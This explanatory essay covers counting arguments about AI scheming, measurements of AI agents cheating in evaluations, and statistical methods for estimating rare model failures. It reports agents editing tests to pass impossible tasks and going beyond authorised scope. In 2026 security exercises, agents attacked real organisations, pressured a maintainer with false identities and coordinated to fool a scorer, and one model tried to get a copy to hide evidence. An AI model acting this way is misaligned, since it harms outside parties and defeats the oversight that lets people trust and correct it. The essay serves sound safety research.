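
Some solutions fit the correct training examples but do poorly on new ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers produced such solutions by training networks on correct examples together with deliberately mislabelled ones. Ordinary training doesn't produce these solutions, and they occupy much less of parameter space than the ones it does produce.

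### When typical solutions are out of reach

In the **binary perceptron** problem, efficient algorithms succeed by finding very atypical solutions. One version has N weights, each either +1 or −1. Each constraint multiplies the weights by N random numbers from a standard normal distribution and requires the sum of the products to lie between −√N and √N. Any given choice of weights has a 68.27% chance of meeting each constraint. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 constraints, the expected number of solutions is therefore 2^10,000 × 0.6827^5,000, or about 10^2,181.

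Nearly all of these solutions are isolated. In a typical one, some totals lie very close to a limit, and changing a single weight pushes about 28 of the 5,000 totals over the limit. The chance that a change breaks no constraint is about 1 in 2 trillion, and there are only 10,000 single changes to try. A search that works by small adjustments therefore has no nearby solutions to guide it.

About 10^926 solutions, fewer than one in 10^1,255, keep every total within half the limit. Changing one weight in such a solution has practically no chance of pushing a total over the full limit, so all 10,000 of its neighbours are also solutions.

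In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance in Neural Networks with Discrete Synapses*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) studied a closely related version in which the weights have to classify random patterns. They found rare regions packed with solutions, which simple learning methods reached easily. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that when either version has few enough constraints per weight, a rare, connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability.

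In this problem, counting solutions would put almost all the probability on the kind the algorithm doesn't return. Baldassi and colleagues found that the rare solutions classify new examples more accurately than typical ones. This might partly explain why gradient descent did so well with little data in the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, whose networks also had binary weights. In other problems, the easily reached solutions could just as well be worse.

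### Counting an AI system's possible goals

**Scheming** means pretending to share the developers' goals in order to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a **counting argument** for expecting it. Many different goals would give a schemer a reason to behave well during training, while a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs more specific goals. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore score well in training, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

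In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer the counting argument with a parody. There are far more ways to memorise the training examples and fail on new ones than to do well on both, so by the same reasoning neural networks should always fail on new examples. But in the digit experiment, more than half of the networks that gradient descent finds make three or fewer errors, although only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings does that well. Belrose and Pope blame the **principle of indifference**, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability.

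One defender replies that the parody should count parameter settings instead of functions. A network can implement a simple function with many different parameter settings, since the parameters it doesn't need can take almost any value. If you count the settings, you correctly predict that networks generalise. A critic then asks what the counting adds if simplicity makes some functions likely.

The defender has a point, because Madhow and Wang's proof does compare the volumes of good and bad parameter settings. But the argument about schemers counts goals, and many kinds of schemer could together take up less of the parameter space than a few kinds of honest system. To repair the argument in the same way, someone would have to show that the parameter settings that produce schemers take up more space than those that produce honest systems.

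Carlsmith also has a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this version isn't especially principled, and Belrose and Pope think it relies on the same mistake. He welcomes the criticism in a reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and says experiments are the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

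A separate argument in his report is closer to how searches behave. He supposes that training pushes a system towards the nearest goal that scores well, and argues that because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be the nearest. Whether this is true depends on how far each goal is from the system's starting goals, not on whether most parameter settings that fit the training data are honest or scheming.

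### Bertrand's chord

A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, restates the objection using Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and then a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle opposite.
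- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the half nearer the centre.
- If you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method of choosing a chord spreads probability evenly over something different, so requiring an even spread doesn't determine the answer. The post concludes that "random" means nothing until you describe the process that generates the chord. Similarly, the share of dangerous AI systems depends on whether you spread probability evenly over goals, programs or parameters.

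A commenter objects that real AI systems come from some definite process, even if we are unsure what it is like. The commenter argues that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals that process might draw from, unless someone built very specific information into it. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, so it needs a way of weighting the possible spaces, which raises the original problem again.

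The choice of what to draw at random can change a probability by far more than a factor of two, the largest difference between Bertrand's three answers. In the digit experiment, drawing parameter settings instead of labellings raises the probability of three or fewer errors from one in 10²⁵ to more than a half. So the commenter could not dismiss the choice by pointing out that a factor of two hardly matters to a claim about one chance in a trillion.

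To define the space, the commenter imagines every possible setting of an enormous network's parameters. A few settings would give a superintelligent system, and a vanishingly small fraction of those systems would be friendly. The author accepts that this is a more reasonable starting point, but makes the same argument about animals. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces clever animals with legs quite easily. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours systems that don't kill people, as evolution favours animals with legs.

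Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found working proteins because very few possible proteins work. Both arguments leave out the search process. But we already know that evolution found working proteins, whereas nobody has yet seen training produce a safe superintelligent system.

The two sides of the 2026 exchange end up fairly close. *counting arguments in ai safety* accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train AI systems. The commenter says that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training, and illustrates this with admittedly made-up chances of friendliness: one in 10^9,999 for a random superintelligent network, about 20% for one that begins with ordinary pretraining, and perhaps 50% after further training.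 On those figures, somebody who knew only the count would be almost certain of disaster, but learning about the training would leave them undecided.

### From a count to a probability

To use a count of solutions to predict what a search will return, you need to know what the search varies. Evolution varies sequences and training varies parameters, so a count of shapes or goals has to be weighted by how many sequences or parameter settings produce each one. The weighted count is enough only if the search samples evenly, like the one Madhow and Wang analyse.

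For any other search, you also need to know where it starts and what steps it can take. Schaper and Louis had to count the mutations leading out of the starting shape to predict which shapes would appear. Developers training an AI system to do tasks usually start with a model already trained on a great deal of human writing, so the parameter settings near that model matter much more than the average over all settings.

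The result also depends on how long the search can run and when it stops. Stopping at the first solution works much like conditioning on success, so a harmful solution stays rare if the search finds it far less often than harmless ones. A long search that keeps the best solution it finds works more like best-of-N, and the same harmful solution can become the most likely result if it scores highest.

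## How often do AI agents take harmful routes when a task is repeated?

An AI **agent** is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end quite differently. When the model, task and environment are fixed, the agent is a search procedure that researchers can run repeatedly. They can use the share of runs that take a harmful route to estimate how likely the search is to take it, without counting plans or goals.

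An estimate of how often AI agents take harmful routes holds only for the conditions of the test. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that some of them had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. It also built a simulation that recreated part of the problem, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the simulated task had no solution within the rules, and models can have faced that situation in very few of the 481 million transcripts.

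### Taking away the honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when they cannot pass a task's tests without breaking the rules. For *ImpossibleBench*, they took programming tasks from two established collections, one of short problems and one of repairs to real software with many files, and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the correct answer for some input was 2, a test might require 3. The agents could see and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. They were instructed to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

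An agent cannot pass honestly in this experiment, so every pass involves cheating. But the agent can also fail, as the process can with the 5-second wish. The experiment measures how often the agent cheats instead of failing.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks when one test was changed so that only a wrong answer would pass. It cheated on 2.9% of the short problems with the same kind of change. The agents also had more tools for the repair tasks, which might explain part of the difference.

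The next table covers a harder version, in which two tests contradict each other. It includes o3, an older OpenAI model.

| Task and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs, with an option to stop and call a human | 9% | 12% |

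Even the loose instructions forbade changing the tests. The strict ones also told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The wording changed what the agents did when they were stuck, but it made no statistically significant difference to their scores on the original, solvable problems.

The last row is the best evidence that agents cheat more when acceptable routes are blocked. GPT-5 cheated about a sixth as often when it could stop and call a human, which gave it an acceptable way to finish. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so it helps only if the model tends to use it.

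Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on the original repair tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory tasks.

The harm in these experiments is mild. The user gets a program that passes its tests but doesn't do what the instructions asked. This did no damage in the laboratory, though the same failure could matter a lot in a hospital.

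### When a cheat counts as a success

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has seen the same behaviour in tests that weren't designed to provoke it. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that models such as o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on its research-engineering tasks.

In June 2026, cheating was frequent enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) was estimating the **time horizon** of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual practice. It is 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if METR discards the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours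 if cheating counts as success.

Each way of counting cheating runs estimates a different probability. Suppose that a model attempts a task ten times, succeeds honestly in four runs, cheats in three and fails in three. Counting the cheats as failures gives a 40% chance of honest success, and counting them as successes gives a 70% chance of passing by any route. Discarding them leaves four successes out of seven, or a 57% chance of success given that the model doesn't cheat. That figure measures ability only if the model would have done equally well in the other three runs without cheating, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do.

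Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for Sol on several informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

Cheating rates also depend on the denominator. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a secondhand summary of earlier METR work, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. If the models succeeded a fifth of the time, only about 3% of all runs would have succeeded by cheating.

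### How common is cheating on security tests?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI agents can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, looks at how often agents go outside the permitted scope or break a rule to get it. Nobody prompted them to. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), there were 475 runs for each of five models, and The Decoder gives the rates:

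| Model | Runs with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, since an observed rate of 14.1% is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 17.5%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for chance to explain.

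AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because it used another language model to detect cheating, and that model can miss some cases. In the programming experiments, automatic monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger repairs. If a monitor catches one model's cheating more reliably than another's, it can also rank the two models in the wrong order. Asking models about their cheating is no substitute for monitoring, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

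The label "cheating" also covers actions of very different severity, from looking up a solution online to attacking a machine outside the exercise. In one AISI test that a mistake had made impossible to complete, an agent used an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it might have succeeded against weaker defences.

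### Unsanctioned actions on the real internet

A more serious case followed within days. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. It found that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
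| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would be misleading, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

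The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, the task listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for. The programmer Simon Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with unrestricted network access and no filters attacked real targets.

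He is right that the set-up made the attacks possible, but that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 produced nearly all of them. If the other five models had shared its 21% rate, and the runs were independent, the chance of 44 clean runs would have been about one in 30,000. The count doesn't show whether those models were better behaved or less able to carry out such an attack.

Agents seem to behave very differently when harm wouldn't help with the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused to do the research. Sabotage presumably wouldn't have helped those agents finish their work. In the AISI incident, by contrast, the agents were still trying to solve the exercise,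 and Anthropic says its own models were too during their break-ins.

### Worse in one test, better in another

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

OpenAI's own tests found that Astra exceeded its authorisation less often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, also says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, and mentions a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take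 unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

Both sets of results can be correct, because each describes a model in a particular environment. Astra might respect a clearly marked boundary better than Sol and still be more likely to attack somebody else's software when doing so seems the best way to finish a difficult task. Sol's rate of unauthorised behaviour was 48%, 12.6% or 3%, depending on the test and on what counted as unauthorised, so any one of these figures is incomplete without those details.

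It also matters whether a test counts attempted attacks or completed ones. Suppose two models each start an attack in 40% of runs, but one finishes a quarter of its attacks and the other finishes three quarters. They complete attacks in 10% and 30% of runs, respectively. You need both the attempt rate and the completion rate to tell whether a model completes more attacks because it attempts more or because it succeeds more often.

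### Seven hundred agents, one failure

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened.

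Around 58% of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, 3.5% of them joined. Because the agents influenced one another, neither figure measures the chance that an agent working alone would have attacked Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and started looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. They shared ways to fool the automatic scorer and divided up the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The attack grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board had joined in.

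An invented example shows how such influence affects the risk per agent. Suppose a company launches 20,000 agents at a time. In 99 launches out of 100, no message board appears and no agent attacks anything. In the other launch, a message board appears and 700 agents attack something. The average risk per agent across all the launches is 0.035%.

| | If agents failed independently | What happens in the example |
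|---|---|---|
| Launches with at least one attacker | 99.9% | 1% |
| Typical number of attackers in those launches | about 7 | 700 |

An attack is rare and very large, but treating the agents as independent makes it look almost inevitable and fairly small. Multiplying their individual probabilities also greatly underestimates the chance that several agents attack together. The chance that two particular agents both attack is 100 times the square of 0.035%, and for ten particular agents, the true chance is 10¹⁸ times the product. A company that relies on ten copies of a model to check one another could therefore be far less safe than it thinks, because the copies could all fail together.

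Agents can also fail in the same way without communicating. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. All four had the same task, whose fictional target shared a name with that company. Because the same model made the same mistake on the same task, these runs are much weaker evidence about other tasks than mistakes on four different tasks would be.

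A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. Another Anthropic model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic then restarted the model from points within that run, and most of the new attempts continued the attack, so the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

The 43 runs of Mythos 5 in the AISI exercise weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, 9 out of 43 would fit a true rate of about 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is greater, because some of the nine might not have happened without an earlier one.

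Testing one isolated agent thousands of times would miss any failure that requires a group. The Hugging Face investigation can't show how often such failures happen, because the investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts from agents that had used the board and had no comparable sample of agents that never found it. Most of the activity also came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts Sol's share at roughly 5% in his summary of the report.

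### Blocked routes, training or ability?

Agents are more likely to take harmful routes when legitimate ones are blocked. In one of the cleanest comparisons in this research, giving GPT-5 a way to stop reduced its cheating on the same task from 54% to 9%. The Hugging Face attack also began with impossible tasks, and in some of the AISI runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that nothing within the rules would work.

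But agents sometimes take unsanctioned actions even when the legitimate route is open. AISI reports that this happened in some runs where the agents had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. A blocked route also isn't enough to make cheating likely, since GPT-5 cheated on only 1% of the impossible short problems when its instructions were strict. Agents can usually fail the task instead of cheating, and how often they do depends on how developers train them and what their instructions say.

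In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Newer models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Anthropic also found that adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced **biased reasoning**, its term for interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. This supports the idea that training matters, although the test measured reasoning, not attacks.

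The fall from 80% to 30% is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A simulation can't show how often they would do the same to a real company. During the real incident, Mythos 5 also said, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

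The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did on the software repairs, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its security tests. Capability probably affects how much harm an agent does more than how often it does harm, because a weak agent can edit a test but can't run a long campaign against a software project. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its cheating rate stayed the same.

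Comparisons between released models can't separate the effects of ability and training, because developers change both at once. A better experiment would train the same starting model in two ways and run both versions on matched tasks, with and without an honest solution. Researchers would also have to record attempted and completed harm separately. None of the incidents came from an experiment like this, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

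A clear fall in the measured rate could mean that a model misbehaves less often or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less often in tests, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

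## How are unseen failures estimated, and when do they outweigh common ones?

If a failure happens in about 10% of runs, a developer can measure how often it happens by running the agent a few hundred times. A much rarer failure may never appear in a test. Even after an agent completes 3,000 test runs without causing a disaster, the developer still has to estimate how likely one is in the next run.

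If every run has the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on p. After n clean runs, the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the **rule of three**.

The bound is not an estimate of the disaster rate, since a rate of one in a million would produce 3,000 clean runs 99.7% of the time and a rate of zero would always produce them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the rate as 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, or about 1 in 3,000 here. But it assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, which is hard to justify for a system designed to be safe.

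If the agent then runs 100 million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 disasters. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. To estimate the rates of rarer failures, researchers need to know more about each run than whether it failed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model gives every possible response a probability, so a request can have a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has never produced one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's **elicitation probability**. They test a small set of requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set:

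1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in the small set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer requests.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves each time:

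| Requests | −log p for the riskiest request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

A test with 1,000 requests supplies the first two rows, and the line supplies the other two.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured how likely Claude models were to write a specific harmful sentence, because calculating a model's probability for a given sentence takes little compute. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

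Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Fitting a straight line still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

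In a smaller experiment, researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would have an elicitation probability above one half.

The line can only describe the mechanisms behind the ten highest scores. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 requests misses the phrase 98% of the time, and when it does, its line can't be used to estimate the risk from that phrase. A test with 100,000 requests includes the phrase 86% of the time.

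Extrapolation also fails if the tail changes shape beyond the observed data. If −log p in the table levelled off at 3, no request would have an elicitation probability above 5%, and the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about seven times too high.

### Making failures common on purpose

**Importance sampling** draws samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common. To correct for this, it weights each failure x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the altered one.

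Suppose a disaster happens only if six independent safety checks all miss a fault, and each misses it one time in ten. The true probability is one in a million, so you would need about 100 million ordinary simulations to see 100 disasters. Instead, you make each check miss half the time. All six now miss in 1 of every 64 simulations, so 6,400 simulations produce about 100 disasters. Each has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, and the estimate is

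100 × 0.000064 / 6,400 = 0.000001

This matches the true probability, with a typical error of about 10%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They adjust a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, then sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. To keep the weights manageable, they can have the unsafe version write only the start of an answer and the original model finish it.

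They tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

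The correction works only if the altered distribution includes all the important ways to fail. Suppose a power surge can also cause the disaster in the example with six checks, with a probability of 5 in a million, bringing the true total to 6 in a million. If the altered simulation produces a surge only once in a billion runs, nearly every set of 6,400 simulations will contain none and give an estimate of about 1 in a million, a sixth of the true value. About one set in 156,000 will contain a surge with a weight of 5,000, which will raise its estimate to 78%. These rare overestimates make the estimates correct on average.

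*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the altered model produces many failures. A researcher who sees a hundred failures may feel confident without noticing that they all have the same cause. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of building an unsafe one, and devotes more computation to partly written answers that look informative.

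### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a system may care more about how it fails than how often. **Adaptive stress testing** searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a pilot's turns. It receives a large bonus for causing a failure, and if a run ends without one, it is penalised according to how far the run was from failure.

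Each disturbance also adds the logarithm of its probability to the algorithm's reward, so less likely disturbances reduce the reward more. Three disturbances with probabilities of 1 in 10 reduce it by 6.9 in total, while a single one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 reduces it by 9.2. If both paths cause a failure, the first gives the higher reward. The algorithm therefore searches for the most likely route to failure, and according to large deviations theory, rare events usually happen by their most likely route.

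*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied its search method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

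One failure came from the way aircraft coordinate in pairs. Each of three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system then told all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18% isn't a collision rate, because the encounters started in dangerous positions and the algorithm then chose difficult disturbances. Lee and colleagues quote a rate of about 0.017% from nearly 6 million simulated encounters that tested another version of the system. The probability of the most likely path to a collision also isn't the total probability of a collision. If 1,000 other paths are each a tenth as likely, together they contribute 100 times as much.

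A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none is possible. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the algorithm may have missed it. Even a successful search may not find the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a newer learning method found failures that were more likely than those found by the kind of search Lee and colleagues had used.

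The search also can't find anything the simulator leaves out. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise, so no search could have found a collision caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction or by a faulty sensor. The simulator left out the early warnings that pilots get about nearby traffic, and this omission made some sudden manoeuvres more likely in the simulator than in reality.

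### Estimating from inside the model

Importance sampling and stress testing both have to find an example of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate a failure's probability without one. For three small language models, they estimated how often random text would make a particular word the model's top choice for the next word. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these rates with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

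One method takes the model's internal state just before the output and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Suppose a failure requires two internal signals, A and B, to be high together. In 1,000 runs, A is high once and B is high once, but in different runs. Pairing each A value with each B value gives a million combinations, and one has both high, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. This estimate is right if the signals are independent. But if B is high in a tenth of the runs where A is high, the true rate is one in 10,000, and you would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs.

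Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than this method, and that both beat ordinary sampling. They still think methods based on a model's internals are worth developing, because examples of a failure can be practically impossible to find. For instance, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result from the scrambling function SHA-256, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate because the function's results behave as if they were random.

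Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method approaches the failure in stages. If a tenth of the model's internal states pass the first stage, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

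This reduced the overall bias, but the errors varied more from word to word. Parulekar and Liu trace some estimates that were far too low to a fitted distribution with the wrong tail. They also find that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When underestimates are much worse than false alarms, the method that overestimates can be the better choice.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates how the distribution of a network's internal signals changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. This method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But the networks were simple and had random weights. Training adds structure that the approximations may not capture, so the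 result doesn't yet carry over to language models.

### When the rate changes after the test

A correct estimate can become wrong as soon as people use the system differently. Suppose an agent fails once in a million test runs, but 1% of its real work involves a situation the tests left out, and in that situation it fails once in 1,000 runs. Its overall failure rate is then about 11 in a million.

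Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each harmful request in 25 ways. For one request, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that a model called Phi-4 would answer. For the riskiest rewording, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times as high. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm a figure as low as 5 in a trillion, but a user who phrases the request differently could face a very different risk. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts on a changed set of requests.

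Selection can also raise the failure rate. If the developer starts picking the best of 1,000 answers after the test, the rate can rise by a factor of up to 1,000. Users who want a harmful answer can select for one by repeating a request. If the request produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, somebody who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Fixing the failures that a test finds makes the test less informative. Suppose a search can find the routes that account for 90% of the risk, and the developers block all of them. A tenth of the risk remains, but the next search will find nothing, so the system will look perfectly safe.

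Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate is good, this could prevent failures no one has seen. But the estimate then becomes a proxy, and training can lower it either by making the failure rarer or by making the estimate less accurate, so developers would need a separate way to check the result.

### When rare failures do more harm

Suppose an agent has a common failure that happens once in 100 runs and causes 1 unit of harm, and a rare one that happens once in a million runs and causes 100,000 units. The common failure adds an expected 0.01 units of harm per run, and the rare one adds 0.1. The rare failure is 10,000 times less frequent, but it accounts for about 91% of the expected harm.

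| Runs | Average number of common failures | Chance of at least one rare failure | Expected harm, common | Expected harm, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 30 | 300 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | practically 100% | 1 million | 10 million |

The ratio of expected harm is 10 to 1 in every row. More runs don't increase the rare failure's share of expected harm, but they make it nearly certain to happen at least once. In 100 million runs it happens about 100 times. Someone who looked only at a 3,000-run test would almost always see about 30 units of harm and conclude that the common failure was the whole problem.

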